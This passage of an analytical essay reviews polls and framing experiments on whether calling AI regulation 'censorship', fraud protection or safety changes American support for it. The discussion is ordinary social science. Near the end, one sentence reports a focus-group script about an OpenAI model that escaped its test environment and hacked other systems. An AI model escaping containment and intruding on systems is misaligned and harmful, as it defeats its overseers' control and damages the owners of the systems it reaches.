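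When there are two considerations and their weights add up to 1, the change in attitude equals the weight that moves multiplied by the gap between the two scores, which here is 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. The frame therefore has the most effect on people who think the rule does well on one consideration and badly on the other, and no effect on people who score it the same on both. A voter who thinks a disclosure rule has nothing to do with speech would score it 0 on free speech, and the same shift in weight would lower the voter's attitude only from +1.4 to +1.0. To turn this voter against the rule, an opponent would first have to convince the voter that it restricts speech.

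The censorship frame may do that too, since it usually includes a factual claim. Suppose it convinces the voter in the table that officials will use the rule to control what chatbots say, and the speech score falls from −2 to −4. With the original weights, the overall attitude falls to +0.2. If the weights also move to 0.5 each, it falls to −1.0. The total drop of 1.8 is larger than the 0.6 from the score change alone plus the 0.8 from the weight change alone, because the lower speech score counts for more when the voter gives speech more weight. If the voter then reads the rule and the speech score returns to −2, the attitude recovers only to 0, because the weights are still equal.

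Researchers can't observe v or w directly, so they rely on participants' own ratings, which people may adjust to justify an opinion they already have. For example, someone who has decided that the Klan should be free to rally might rate public order as less important. The model also assumes that a good score on one consideration can always make up for a bad score on another. But some people believe that the government must never compel speech, whatever the benefit, and a fraud frame would probably not change their answer.

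### When both sides claim free speech

Both sides of a dispute sometimes stress the same values. In 2015 Nelson and colleagues reported an experiment in which both sides appealed to free speech and democracy. The 503 participants, who were undergraduates and members of a commercial survey panel, read what looked like an article on a statewide news network's website about a rally by HomeFirst, a fictional group with extreme anti-immigrant views. The software kept them on the page for at least two minutes.

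The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read one of two versions of the article. One presented the rally as consistent with free speech and democracy, because every group has a right to speak and the public benefits from hearing all points of view. The other presented it as a threat to those values, because it would silence people who supported immigration. Some sentences about protecting free expression appeared in both versions.

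| Measure | Free speech favours the rally | Free speech favours a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed to the rally | 19.6% | 37.1% |
| Support for the rally (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.04 |
| Importance of the right to free expression (1 to 7) | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| How well allowing the rally promotes free speech (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.86 |
| How well banning the rally promotes free speech (1 to 5) | 1.94 | 2.40 |
| Liking for HomeFirst (1 to 9) | 4.00 | 3.81 |

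Opposition nearly doubled, a framing effect of 17.5 percentage points. Participants in both groups rated the importance of free expression close to the top of the scale, and the ratings differed only slightly between groups. They differed more on which policy seemed to serve free expression. On this question, the first group scored allowing the rally 2.27 points higher than banning it, compared with 1.46 points in the second group. In the weighing model, the frames mainly changed v on free speech, whereas the frames in the Klan experiments changed w on public order.

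The researchers then estimated how much of the effect passed through each kind of judgment. Judgments about which policy promoted free speech and democracy accounted for about half. Beliefs about the rally's consequences, such as whether people would be afraid to express pro-immigration views, accounted for about a quarter. The rest passed through judgments about safety, judgments about the importance of free speech, and liking for the group. These shares are less certain than the effect itself because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the judgments. Participants could have formed an opinion of the rally first and fitted their judgments to it, as Nelson and colleagues accept. They reply that people who merely followed the article's general drift should also have liked HomeFirst less, but the difference in liking was small and could easily be due to chance.

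They also say that both versions contained the same objective claims about what would happen, which slightly overstates the similarity. All participants read that critics feared harassment and intimidation, but only the second version made the silencing of opponents its main theme, and participants who read it were more likely to expect people to be afraid to speak. Giving a possible consequence that much space probably makes it seem more likely, so at least part of the effect looks like ordinary persuasion.

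The undergraduates answered an average of 4.32 out of 6 political knowledge questions correctly, compared with 3.11 for the panel members. They were also more tolerant of the rally. Yet the frames changed both groups' opinions by about the same amount, which doesn't fit the idea that frames work mainly by giving information to people who lack it. This is a weak test, though, because the researchers had invented HomeFirst, so nobody in either group knew anything about it beforehand.

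The dispute over California's training-data law, AB 2013, has the same structure. xAI objects to the law as compelled speech, while the Knight Institute supports it because people need accurate information about the systems they use. Suppose the Knight Institute's argument persuaded the voter in the invented example that the law helps free expression, raising the speech score from −2 to +1. With the equal weights produced by the censorship frame, the voter's attitude would be +1.5 instead of 0. An opponent who stressed free speech to this voter would be drawing attention to a reason to support the law.

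Supporters can't count on this. In an earlier experiment by Paul Brewer and Kimberly Gross, messages for and against school vouchers both appealed to equality. Participants mentioned equality more often afterwards, but their opinions of vouchers did not differ significantly. In the HomeFirst experiment, most participants who read that a ban would protect free speech still thought that allowing the rally would do more for it. Supporters of a disclosure rule may have an easier task, since arguing that publishing information serves free expression is less paradoxical than arguing that banning a speech does.

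### Whether the facts limit the frame

The censorship charge fits some AI rules much better than others, so it matters whether a frame loses its effect when it fits the facts badly. *Interpreting and Tolerating Speech* (2017) reports an experiment in which participants read about a speech that sharply criticised US foreign policy. Different participants read different versions, in which the researchers changed the elites' description of the speech, the ethnicity the speaker seemed to have and what the speaker said. One version included an explicit call for violence. They measured tolerance and what participants inferred about the speaker's motives and the likely consequences.

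The elites' descriptions often had about as much effect as the call for violence. The researchers found this troubling. They had expected that the content might limit a frame's effect, but they saw little evidence that framing effects depended on what the speaker said or on the speaker's ethnicity.

If the same is true of AI, the word "censorship" could reduce support for a required summary of training data about as much as it reduces support for a ban on certain answers. The experiment is only suggestive on this point, because detecting a difference between two framing effects takes many more participants than detecting one effect. "Little evidence" of a difference is therefore weaker than evidence that the effects were equal. The descriptions also came from elites, and the speaker's status can matter as well as the words. A call for violence is easy to recognise, but few people know what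 an AI bill contains, so a misleading description of the bill could affect opinion even more.

### How large framing effects are

A single experiment's result may depend on its topic or wording, so Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing in *Real, but Limited*. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in more realistic studies where participants encountered competing frames.

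Social scientists usually call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. If opinion is evenly split, effects of these sizes change support by about eight and 19 percentage points. If 80% of people already support a rule, they can reduce support by about six and 17 points. The HomeFirst frames produced a gap of about 0.44 standard deviations in support for the rally, so the experiment is fairly typical of the literature.

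The word "censorship" is unlikely to lower support for an AI bill by 17 points. Most framing experiments ask for opinions soon after participants read the frame. The HomeFirst participants also had to spend two uninterrupted minutes on an article, and few voters will do that for an article about an AI bill. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which can inflate an average across studies. An average across many issues can also include large effects on some and none on others.

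The negligible effect on behaviour matters more for legislation. Signing a petition or calling a state senator takes more effort than answering a survey, so a censorship frame could clearly lower support in a poll without prompting any more calls to legislators. The frame could also increase calls by making a small group of existing opponents much more active, but an average would probably not reveal this.

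Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that elites have a limited ability to influence citizens by framing issues, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars believe.

### Why the rally may mislead

The rally experiments are better evidence of how a free-speech frame works than of how much it would change support for an AI rule. Nobody disputes that a government ban on a rally would restrict the speech of people who want to speak there. Whether an AI rule restricts speech is often disputed, especially when the rule requires disclosure, and the party that objects is a company selling a product. Some Americans who would defend an unpopular person's right to speak may care little about a company's wish to keep its datasets private. Others may worry that rules on developers will eventually affect the answers they get as users, a concern that has no equivalent in the rally experiments.

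Tolerance experiments also involve a group that most participants are likely to dislike. Someone who detests the Klan has few reasons other than free speech to let it rally, so a story about free speech supplies the argument most likely to matter. Opponents of an AI rule have many other arguments, such as the cost of complying with different rules in every state. Calling a bill censorship can lower support less among voters who already oppose it because of its cost.

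Free speech also starts with an advantage in American disputes over hate speech. Courts have been very reluctant to limit public debate, and Nelson and colleagues write that free expression usually wins easily against competing values. It has this advantage because Americans have long been familiar with the argument that a free country must tolerate repellent opinions. They may not apply that argument to software, in which case a free-speech frame would be weaker for AI than for a rally.

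Finally, the harm that people fear from a Klan rally, such as a fight in the street, is immediate and easy to picture. Some AI harms are just as concrete, including fraud and fake nude images of a classmate. The dangers behind frontier safety laws, such as a model that helps someone attack a computer network, are further from most people's experience. A voter who finds them abstract may give safety little weight before hearing any frame. The censorship frame would then have less room to reduce that weight, though the rule would also start with less support.

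## How people weigh free speech against harm

AI rules start with broad support. Between June 16 and July 19, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults to judge how much the government has done to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the poll, 68% said too little, 22% the right amount and 8% too much. This is probably the best measure of initial support, because the center uses a panel recruited by random sampling, publishes its exact wording and has asked the question twice this year.

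Three other polls from 2026 point the same way, though their questions differ. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) gives October results from a progressive polling group. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in mid-May.

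| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Millman, October | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Balara, May | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 80% | 83% | 82% | 77% |

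Most Republicans favour more regulation in every row. The figures for independents are the least reliable, because pollsters count people who lean toward a party as members of it, which leaves few independents. Annenberg interviewed only 162 of them in its spring wave. Its topline report gives the share who said "too little" as 61%, but its press summary, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), gives 72%.

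People who want more AI regulation may not support a particular rule, and they may not consider regulation a priority. Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, three times the share in December 2025, but 61% named inflation and the cost of living.

The censorship frame appeals to an already widespread distrust of government. In the USC survey, 59% distrusted the national government to act in society's interest on data centers, and 71% did not trust big technology companies at all. Most people therefore want regulation from a government they do not much trust. An opponent of regulation who warns them that officials abuse power may only be repeating what they have already taken into account.

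None of these questions mentioned free speech. FIRE, the free-speech group, has run two polls that did.

### How FIRE's questions produce its answers

FIRE campaigns against many AI bills, so it has an interest in the results, but it publishes enough detail for readers to check its summaries. Its first poll, which Morning Consult conducted on May 13–15, 2025, covered 2,005 registered voters and dealt mainly with AI in politics. FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents think free speech should be the government's main priority when it makes laws on the use of AI, while 74% think protecting people from misinformation is more important than protecting free speech.

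Taken at face value, these results contradict each other, and at least 51% of voters must have agreed with both statements. The way FIRE counted the answers probably explains this. Its press release, *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), reports that 63% made free speech the main priority, not 77%. A third article, FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics*, gives the figure as 39% and reports that 12% said the view did not describe them at all. The three figures most likely come from one scale of agreement, with the 77% including people who thought the statement described them only slightly.

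FIRE openly follows this pattern in its reports on another question in the poll. It reports that 81% were concerned that officials could use rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism, 69% were at least "moderately" concerned, and 45% were "very" or "extremely" concerned.

| View | Broadest count | Narrowest count |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech should be the main priority in AI laws | 77% | 39% |
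| Protecting people from misinformation matters more than free speech | 74% | 41% |
| Officials could abuse rules on election-related AI content | 81% | 45% |

Free speech and protection from misinformation are within three points of each other on either count. Voters rated the two statements separately, so someone could mildly agree with both without choosing between them. Going by the narrow counts, about four in ten voters seem to feel strongly about each statement, and some may feel strongly about both.

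FIRE also asked voters to choose between two options. Protecting free speech in politics, even if some deceptive content gets through, was preferred by 47%, while 37% preferred stopping deceptive content, even if that meant losing speech the First Amendment would otherwise protect. The mention of that loss may have put some people off the second option. When FIRE asked which does more harm to elections, 60% chose the sharing of AI-generated content over government regulation of it. That result is hard to reconcile with the full title of the third article, which ends with the claim that Americans are "more worried about government censorship".

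The second poll was the January 2026 edition of FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026), which the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth conducted with 1,000 Americans. The lab asked how important it is "for governments to protect free speech" when they regulate how people use AI to express ideas. Of the respondents, 29% said extremely important, 31% very important and 32% somewhat important, which add up to the 92% in FIRE's publicity. The question presupposes regulation and mentions no downside to protecting speech. Someone who wants strict AI rules and someone who wants none could both answer "extremely important", so the results reveal little about whether people want AI regulated.

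Sean Stevens, FIRE's chief research adviser, read the result similarly. In FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), he said that Americans reject "the false choice between regulating AI and protecting free speech." On that reading, the 92% is not evidence that Americans oppose AI rules.

In the same poll, 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about people's everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government's role in regulating human expression that involves AI. "Somewhat" was the middle of five options and the most common answer to both questions. More respondents were very or extremely concerned about everyday use (41%) than about regulation (35%).

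The order of the questions may have increased concern about regulation. FIRE's published results list five questions about free speech before the first one about AI, and the second quotes the First Amendment in full. In the old polls about Communist reporters, asking just one other question first doubled agreement. A survey about free speech has to ask about it somewhere, but the result measures opinion among people who have just been thinking about free speech.

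People's concern also depended on the example. About 41% were very or extremely concerned that officials could use laws on AI-generated content to suppress criticism of elected officials, compared with 25% for laws that would stop a comedian from altering a photo as parody and about 20% for laws that might discourage people from sharing content on social media. Opponents of an AI bill would therefore probably win more support by describing a politician silencing critics than by warning that the bill would discourage expression in general.

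These examples are all output rules or close to them. FIRE did not ask about safety plans, incident reports, audits or summaries of training data, so its polls can't show how people react when someone calls those requirements censorship.

Polls about speech in general vary even more with the wording. In July 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between protecting free speech "so that all voices and opinions can be heard" and limiting it to prevent the spread of misinformation. Eighty percent chose protecting speech and 15% chose limiting it. Two months later, researchers at Florida State University asked 1,447 adults whether freedom of expression should sometimes be restricted when it conflicts with social harmony and inclusivity. Of these, 37% agreed, 43% disagreed and 20% did neither (Institute for Governance and Civics, *Wave 2 Crosstabs (General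 Population)*, 2025). The first question mentioned a benefit of free speech and called the alternative "limiting" it, while the second proposed an exception in cases of conflict, which is easier to accept. The polls also differed in subject and sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

### Rating arguments before deciding

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a method closer to a real debate. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal, rate arguments for and against it as convincing or unconvincing, and then say whether they favour it. Experts from each side review the text beforehand.

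In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered a requirement that AI systems pass a government test before anyone uses them for decisions such as hiring or medical coverage. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against such regulation convincing, and 77% to 84% found the arguments for it convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the test, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

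In the 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters, the equivalent figure was 81%, and between 49% and 66% found the arguments against the test convincing. Opponents' arguments seem to have become more appealing in 2025, while support stayed almost the same. The comparison is rough because the 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the 2025 survey sampled all adults.

The arguments that the Program for Public Consultation quotes from 2025 concern innovation, the speed of the private sector and companies' privacy. Speech did come up in the questionnaire for its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The arguments below are those closest to the censorship frame, along with a constitutional argument against a disclosure rule.

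| Proposal in 2024 | Argument against it | Found it convincing | Favoured the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes important decisions | Officials could build their own bias and values into the tests | 66% | 81% |
| Disclosure to the government, on request, of how an AI was trained | The Constitution doesn't let officials search property whenever they like | 68% | 72% |
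| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | Restricting free expression violates the First Amendment | 53% | 83% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | The technology has good uses, and a ban would stop a form of expression | 45% | 84% |
| Ban on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent | The First Amendment protects some content that is awful | 41% | 86% |

Respondents always read the opponents' argument last before deciding, so any advantage from being read last would have gone to the opponents.

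People often found an argument against a proposal convincing and still supported the proposal. At least 36% of respondents must have done so on deepfake labels, since 53% found the free-expression argument convincing and 83% favoured the rule. Under the weighing model, they gave free speech some weight but gave the harm more. They may also have agreed with only part of the argument, which included the claims that Photoshop images need no label and that people would strip the labels off.

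The free-expression argument was least convincing against the ban on sexual deepfakes, where the victim is easy to picture. The warning about biased officials, which doesn't mention speech, did much better. It was the most convincing of the five arguments against government testing, with 62% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans accepting it. This warning applies Lukianoff's complaint about who defines "safety" to a testing rule. Warnings about biased officials may have broader appeal than First Amendment arguments, though the two arguments concerned different proposals.

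Disclosure had the least support of the five proposals, which counts slightly against the view that it is the hardest rule to call censorship. But the argument against it was about searches and property, and respondents did not rate a compelled-speech argument like xAI's. The proposal also required companies to give information to the government, whereas AB 2013 requires them to publish it.

The Maryland method can't isolate the effect of any one argument. Everyone who considered a proposal read the arguments on both sides, so no group decided without seeing the First Amendment argument. Ratings of "convincing" are also self-reported, and someone may call an argument convincing out of politeness or fairness. The final figures are best read as support among people who have spent some time on both cases, which few voters will do for a real bill.

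### Free speech and harm online

The longest survey series on restricting content comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked whether the government should act against false information on the internet, "even if it limits freedom of information". Brown (2025) reports in *Fewer People Support Censoring False Information Online* that support for government action fell from 55% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, while support for action by technology companies fell from 65% to 60%. Support for restricting extremely violent content fell more, from 60% to 52% for government action and from 71% to 58% for company action.

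According to AEI's *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* (2025), support for government restrictions on false information fell from 70% to 58% among Democrats but rose from 39% to 43% among Republicans. These figures don't support crediting the overall decline to Republican politicians, who accused the Biden administration of censorship throughout this period. Republicans presumably heard that charge most often from politicians they trusted, yet they became slightly more willing to let the government act.

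AEI, a conservative think tank, offers the simpler explanation that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, only 40% of Democrats wanted such restrictions. Overall support was 39% in 2018 and 48% in 2021, which makes the recent fall look less dramatic.

Other polls fit AEI's explanation. More in Common's *How Americans View Free Speech* describes a 2020 study in which 66% of Democrats agreed that free speech is conditional and that the government should limit the freedom of people who threaten violence, while 67% of Republicans called it unconditional. By January 2026, with Trump back in office, Democrats were more worried about the federal government deciding what speech to allow than about fake news, by 74% to 21%, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). Republicans were more worried about fake news, by 58% to 38%. The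 word "censorship" may therefore alarm different people depending on who would enforce the rule.

Brown and AEI both put "censoring" or "censorship" in their headlines, but Pew asked about taking steps to "restrict" false information. Nobody knows how many of the 51% who agreed would still have agreed if Pew had used "censor" instead.

*Resolving Content Moderation Dilemmas Between Free Speech and Harmful Misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a case to estimate how much each one matters. Americans read about social media posts that denied, for example, the Holocaust or the result of an election, and decided whether to remove the post and whether to penalise the account. Most preferred to remove the posts. They were more willing to act when the consequences were severe or the account's owner had done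 it before, but the owner's political party made little difference. On every topic, Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove posts.

Disagreement about what is false does not fully explain that gap. For *Partisan Conflict over Content Moderation Is More Than Disagreement about Facts* (2023), Appel, Pan and Roberts showed people false headlines. Republicans who accepted that a headline was false were still about half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to regard its removal as censorship. For some people, "censorship" expresses a settled view about who should decide what gets removed, regardless of whether the content is true.

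Both experiments concerned posts by people, and opinions may differ about text written by AI. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how important certain features were to them when choosing an AI service. Measures to stop the AI from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content scored 5.65 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany, while promoting an aspirational view of society scored 4.55 and 4.43.

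Surprisingly, people who supported free speech more strongly also gave slightly more importance to blocking harmful content. Each extra point on the free-speech scale was associated with an increase of about 0.08 points, and the association was weaker in the United States than in Germany. In research on social media, by contrast, concern for free speech often predicts resistance to moderation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech.

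The survey asked about product features, though, and many people who want a company to block dangerous answers would object if the government ordered it to. People who value free speech may also simply tend to rate most principles as important.

Free-speech advocates have found a similar tolerance for limits on AI. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation*, the head of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, describes its survey of 33 countries. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support was lowest for political deepfakes, at no more than 38% in any country. The author finds these answers worrying because most democracies protect a person's right to offend a religion. The answers also suggest that some people would accept even the kind of output rule that the censorship charge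 fits best.

### What a poll would need to measure the frame

None of these polls randomly assigned the censorship frame, so none measured its effect. The gap between Annenberg's 68% and FIRE's 92% is not a framing effect, because the two questions were about different things. Pew's decline is not a framing effect either, because a new president took office between its two surveys.

In the Maryland survey, 79% favoured the testing requirement, so it would keep a majority even after a medium-sized framing effect, if results from other issues carry over to AI. The polls can't confirm that they do. Many respondents may also have heard the censorship frame before the survey, in which case the 79% already reflects part of its effect and hearing it again might change little.

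A modest change to the Maryland survey would directly test how the First Amendment argument affects support. The program could show the argument to a random half of its respondents and leave it out for the rest. With about 600 people in each half and support near 80%, the margin of error on the difference would be about four and a half points, and the survey would detect a true drop of six points roughly seven times in ten.

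## Randomised tests of how AI rules and risks are described

No published experiment appears to have described an AI safety requirement as censorship to a randomly chosen group and not to others. The Maryland survey included a related argument, that officials could build their own bias into mandatory tests of AI. In 2025 this was again the most convincing of the five arguments against the rule, and 69% of respondents found it convincing, including 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its effect on support is unknown because every respondent read it.

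The randomised experiments on AI policy vary details such as how beneficial AI sounds, how political campaigns use it, or what a regulation is for. They give some idea of how much descriptions change opinion on AI rules, but none mentions censorship.

### Good news and bad news about AI

In May 2024, researchers gave more than 3,000 Americans either one of two mock news articles of about 400 words or only a one-sentence definition of AI. One article described gains in health care, work, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but predicted harm, such as students who never learn to write well. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article about harm lowered expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The favourable article raised expectations by 0.40 but had no detectable effect on views of regulation.

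The comparison with the control group is weaker than it looks because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The people left in the article groups may therefore have been more patient than the control group, which could explain some of the difference between them.

The length of a description may also affect how much it changes opinion. An earlier experiment described AI in a single sentence, with pictures, as either a source of progress or a danger that could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% with no description, 59% with the favourable one and 55% with the unfavourable one. For a voter, hearing a bill called censorship in passing is more like reading that single sentence than reading a full article.

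*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment that divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text about AI and the environment, and the fifth read nothing. Two texts stressed benefits such as more efficient buildings, and two stressed costs, including the claim that AI uses as much energy as some countries. The researchers attributed each text to a scientist or a journalist, and the choice of source made little difference.

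The texts changed beliefs much more than policy views. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable texts raised the belief that AI would help the environment by about 21 points, and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 29. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, also measured on a 200-point scale, rose by 5.4 points after the unfavourable texts and fell by 4.2 after the favourable ones.

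Even those small shifts are uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only an effect in the predicted direction as evidence. On that test, the chance of seeing a rise this large if the texts had no effect was 2.7%. On the more common two-sided test, it would be about 5.4%, just over the usual 5% limit. The fall in support after the favourable texts is not statistically significant on either test.

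In this experiment, favourable texts about energy use in buildings raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, which suggests that a description works better when it closely matches the policy. If that pattern holds for speech, the censorship frame should reduce support for an output rule more than for a disclosure rule. The earlier experiment on a foreign policy speech suggests otherwise, because its framing effects depended little on what the speaker had said.

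Political messages produced clearer shifts. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either nothing or one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation. The pessimistic statement forecast fewer jobs and worse conditions, then promised to protect workers. The optimistic one forecast growth and new jobs, then promised to promote the technology. A balanced statement combined the two.

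Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The reasons people gave changed more than their positions did. The pessimistic statement raised mentions of job losses by 12 points, and the optimistic one raised pro-market arguments by 8.

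The optimistic statement reduced general demand for intervention, but when Battiston and colleagues asked people for their preferred policy, it seemed to slightly increase the share who picked regulation, redistribution or education. Describing AI rules as censorship could likewise make "AI regulation" less popular in polls without making a particular rule less popular.

About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions on AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one on Change.org. Statements that were not pessimistic lowered the share willing to sign by about three percentage points, perhaps because people who hear that AI brings benefits feel less need to act.

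### Deception in election campaigns

The closest test of a fraud frame concerns election campaigns. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) began with a survey of 1,199 Americans about fifteen ways that campaigns use AI. Between 64% and 70% thought each deceptive use, such as a deepfake or a deceptive robocall, violated campaign norms. But about 48% also thought it a violation to use AI for ordinary work such as allocating a campaign's resources, and 53% objected to AI transcription.

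In June 2024, the researchers randomly divided another 1,985 Americans into four groups. One group read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, another about AI in internal campaign work, and a third about AI in voter outreach. The fourth read nothing. Participants then said whether they supported an immediate, temporary ban on developing and using powerful AI.

Of the people who read nothing, 29% supported this moratorium, compared with 38% of those who read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could be anywhere from three to 15 points. People who read about deception also gave more support to stricter oversight of AI in elections and to putting safety ahead of innovation, and were more likely to report a loss of personal control.

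The researchers then tested whether voters punish a party for using AI deceptively. They recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents and told some that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, some that Republican candidates had, and the rest nothing. Democrats and Republicans both thought such conduct by their own party violated norms, but they did not rate the party lower, and neither did independents. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a change is small enough to ignore rather than merely too small to detect, and found no substantial change in any group's view of either party.

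The information changed views of the technology but not of the parties, probably in part because partisans excuse their own side. People may also already think so badly of the opposing party that one more accusation makes little difference. Democrats became more supportive of a moratorium whichever party they read about. Their support started at 28%, compared with 39% among Republicans who read nothing.

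This is good evidence that stories about deception can raise support for restricting AI. It is weaker evidence about the fraud frame, because nobody in the experiment read a description of a rule. Participants learned about campaign practices that some of them may never have heard of. The researchers then asked about a halt to powerful AI, which goes far beyond any of the state laws now in dispute.

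The rise from 29% to 38% still gives a rough idea of scale. It is a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations, small to medium by the usual convention. If a fraud frame moved opinion of a disclosure rule by the same amount, support would rise from 70% to about 78%. That would be a large gain for a bill's supporters, but this estimate assumes that describing a rule as protection from deception has as much effect as giving people examples of deception, which seems optimistic.

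### Safety or innovation as the purpose of a rule

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to varying the description of a rule. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The stated purpose of each proposal was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. The researchers also randomly varied whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

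People chose proposals with the safety purpose 12 percentage points more often than those with the innovation purpose, about four times the gap for either of the other features. The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

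The preference for safety was among the strongest in the United States, and it did not depend on whether people leaned left or right. It was stronger among people who considered AI risky or unpredictable. Rules meant to promote innovation also had some support, averaging above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

These results may reflect more than framing, because safety and innovation imply different policies. A law meant to protect people from AI would probably contain tests or limits, while one meant to strengthen innovation might contain subsidies or exemptions. Participants knew only three things about each proposal, so they had good reason to infer the rest from its purpose. Every proposal also had a stated purpose, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the appeal of safety and how much from doubts about innovation.

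*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation, even when the question included the opponents' economic argument that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. The poll did not compare this question with a neutral one, so the argument could still have lowered support.

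### Frames, facts and policies

The table lists these experiments' effects on policy opinions and what differed between the groups besides emphasis. The effects are not all in the same units, so they can't be ranked by size from the table alone.

| Experiment | Description | Effect on policy opinion | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news articles | Harms of AI | +0.21 on a 7-point scale of the importance of regulation | Predictions about jobs, health and schools |
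| Mock news articles | Benefits of AI | No detectable effect on the same scale | Predictions about the same subjects |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental costs | +5.4 on a 200-point scale of support for regulation | Facts about energy use |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental benefits | −4.2 on the same scale, uncertain | Facts about energy savings |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic statement | +6.7 percentage points for intervention | Forecasts and a promise of protection |
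| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic statement | −2.6 percentage points for intervention | Forecasts and a promise of promotion |
| Jungherr and colleagues | Deception by campaigns | +9 percentage points for a moratorium | Examples of deceptive conduct |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Safety rather than innovation | 12 percentage points in choices between proposals | The purpose of the rule |

None of these experiments cleanly isolates the effect of describing the same rule in different ways. The effects in the campaign and environmental experiments probably came largely from new facts. In the environmental experiment, people who read any of the texts rated their knowledge of the subject about four or five points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who read nothing, apparently because they had learned that it was more complicated than they thought. The political statements combined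 policy promises with economic forecasts, so their effects could have come from either.

Polls can produce even larger differences when they change the policy on offer. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, compared an identically worded ban on local data centers with two alternatives. 57% preferred the ban to a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred it to one subject to safety, security and transparency rules. People may not have changed their minds about data centers, because the second question gave them a better alternative.

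In the same survey, support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, but those questions also described different policies. For example, 59% supported national-security testing of the most capable models, while 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release.

New events can change what people find believable. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 that reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not persuade conservatives that catastrophic risks were plausible. The August script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The two rounds were not a randomised comparison,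 and other parts of the script also changed, but a report of a real incident plainly gives people new information as well as a different emphasis.

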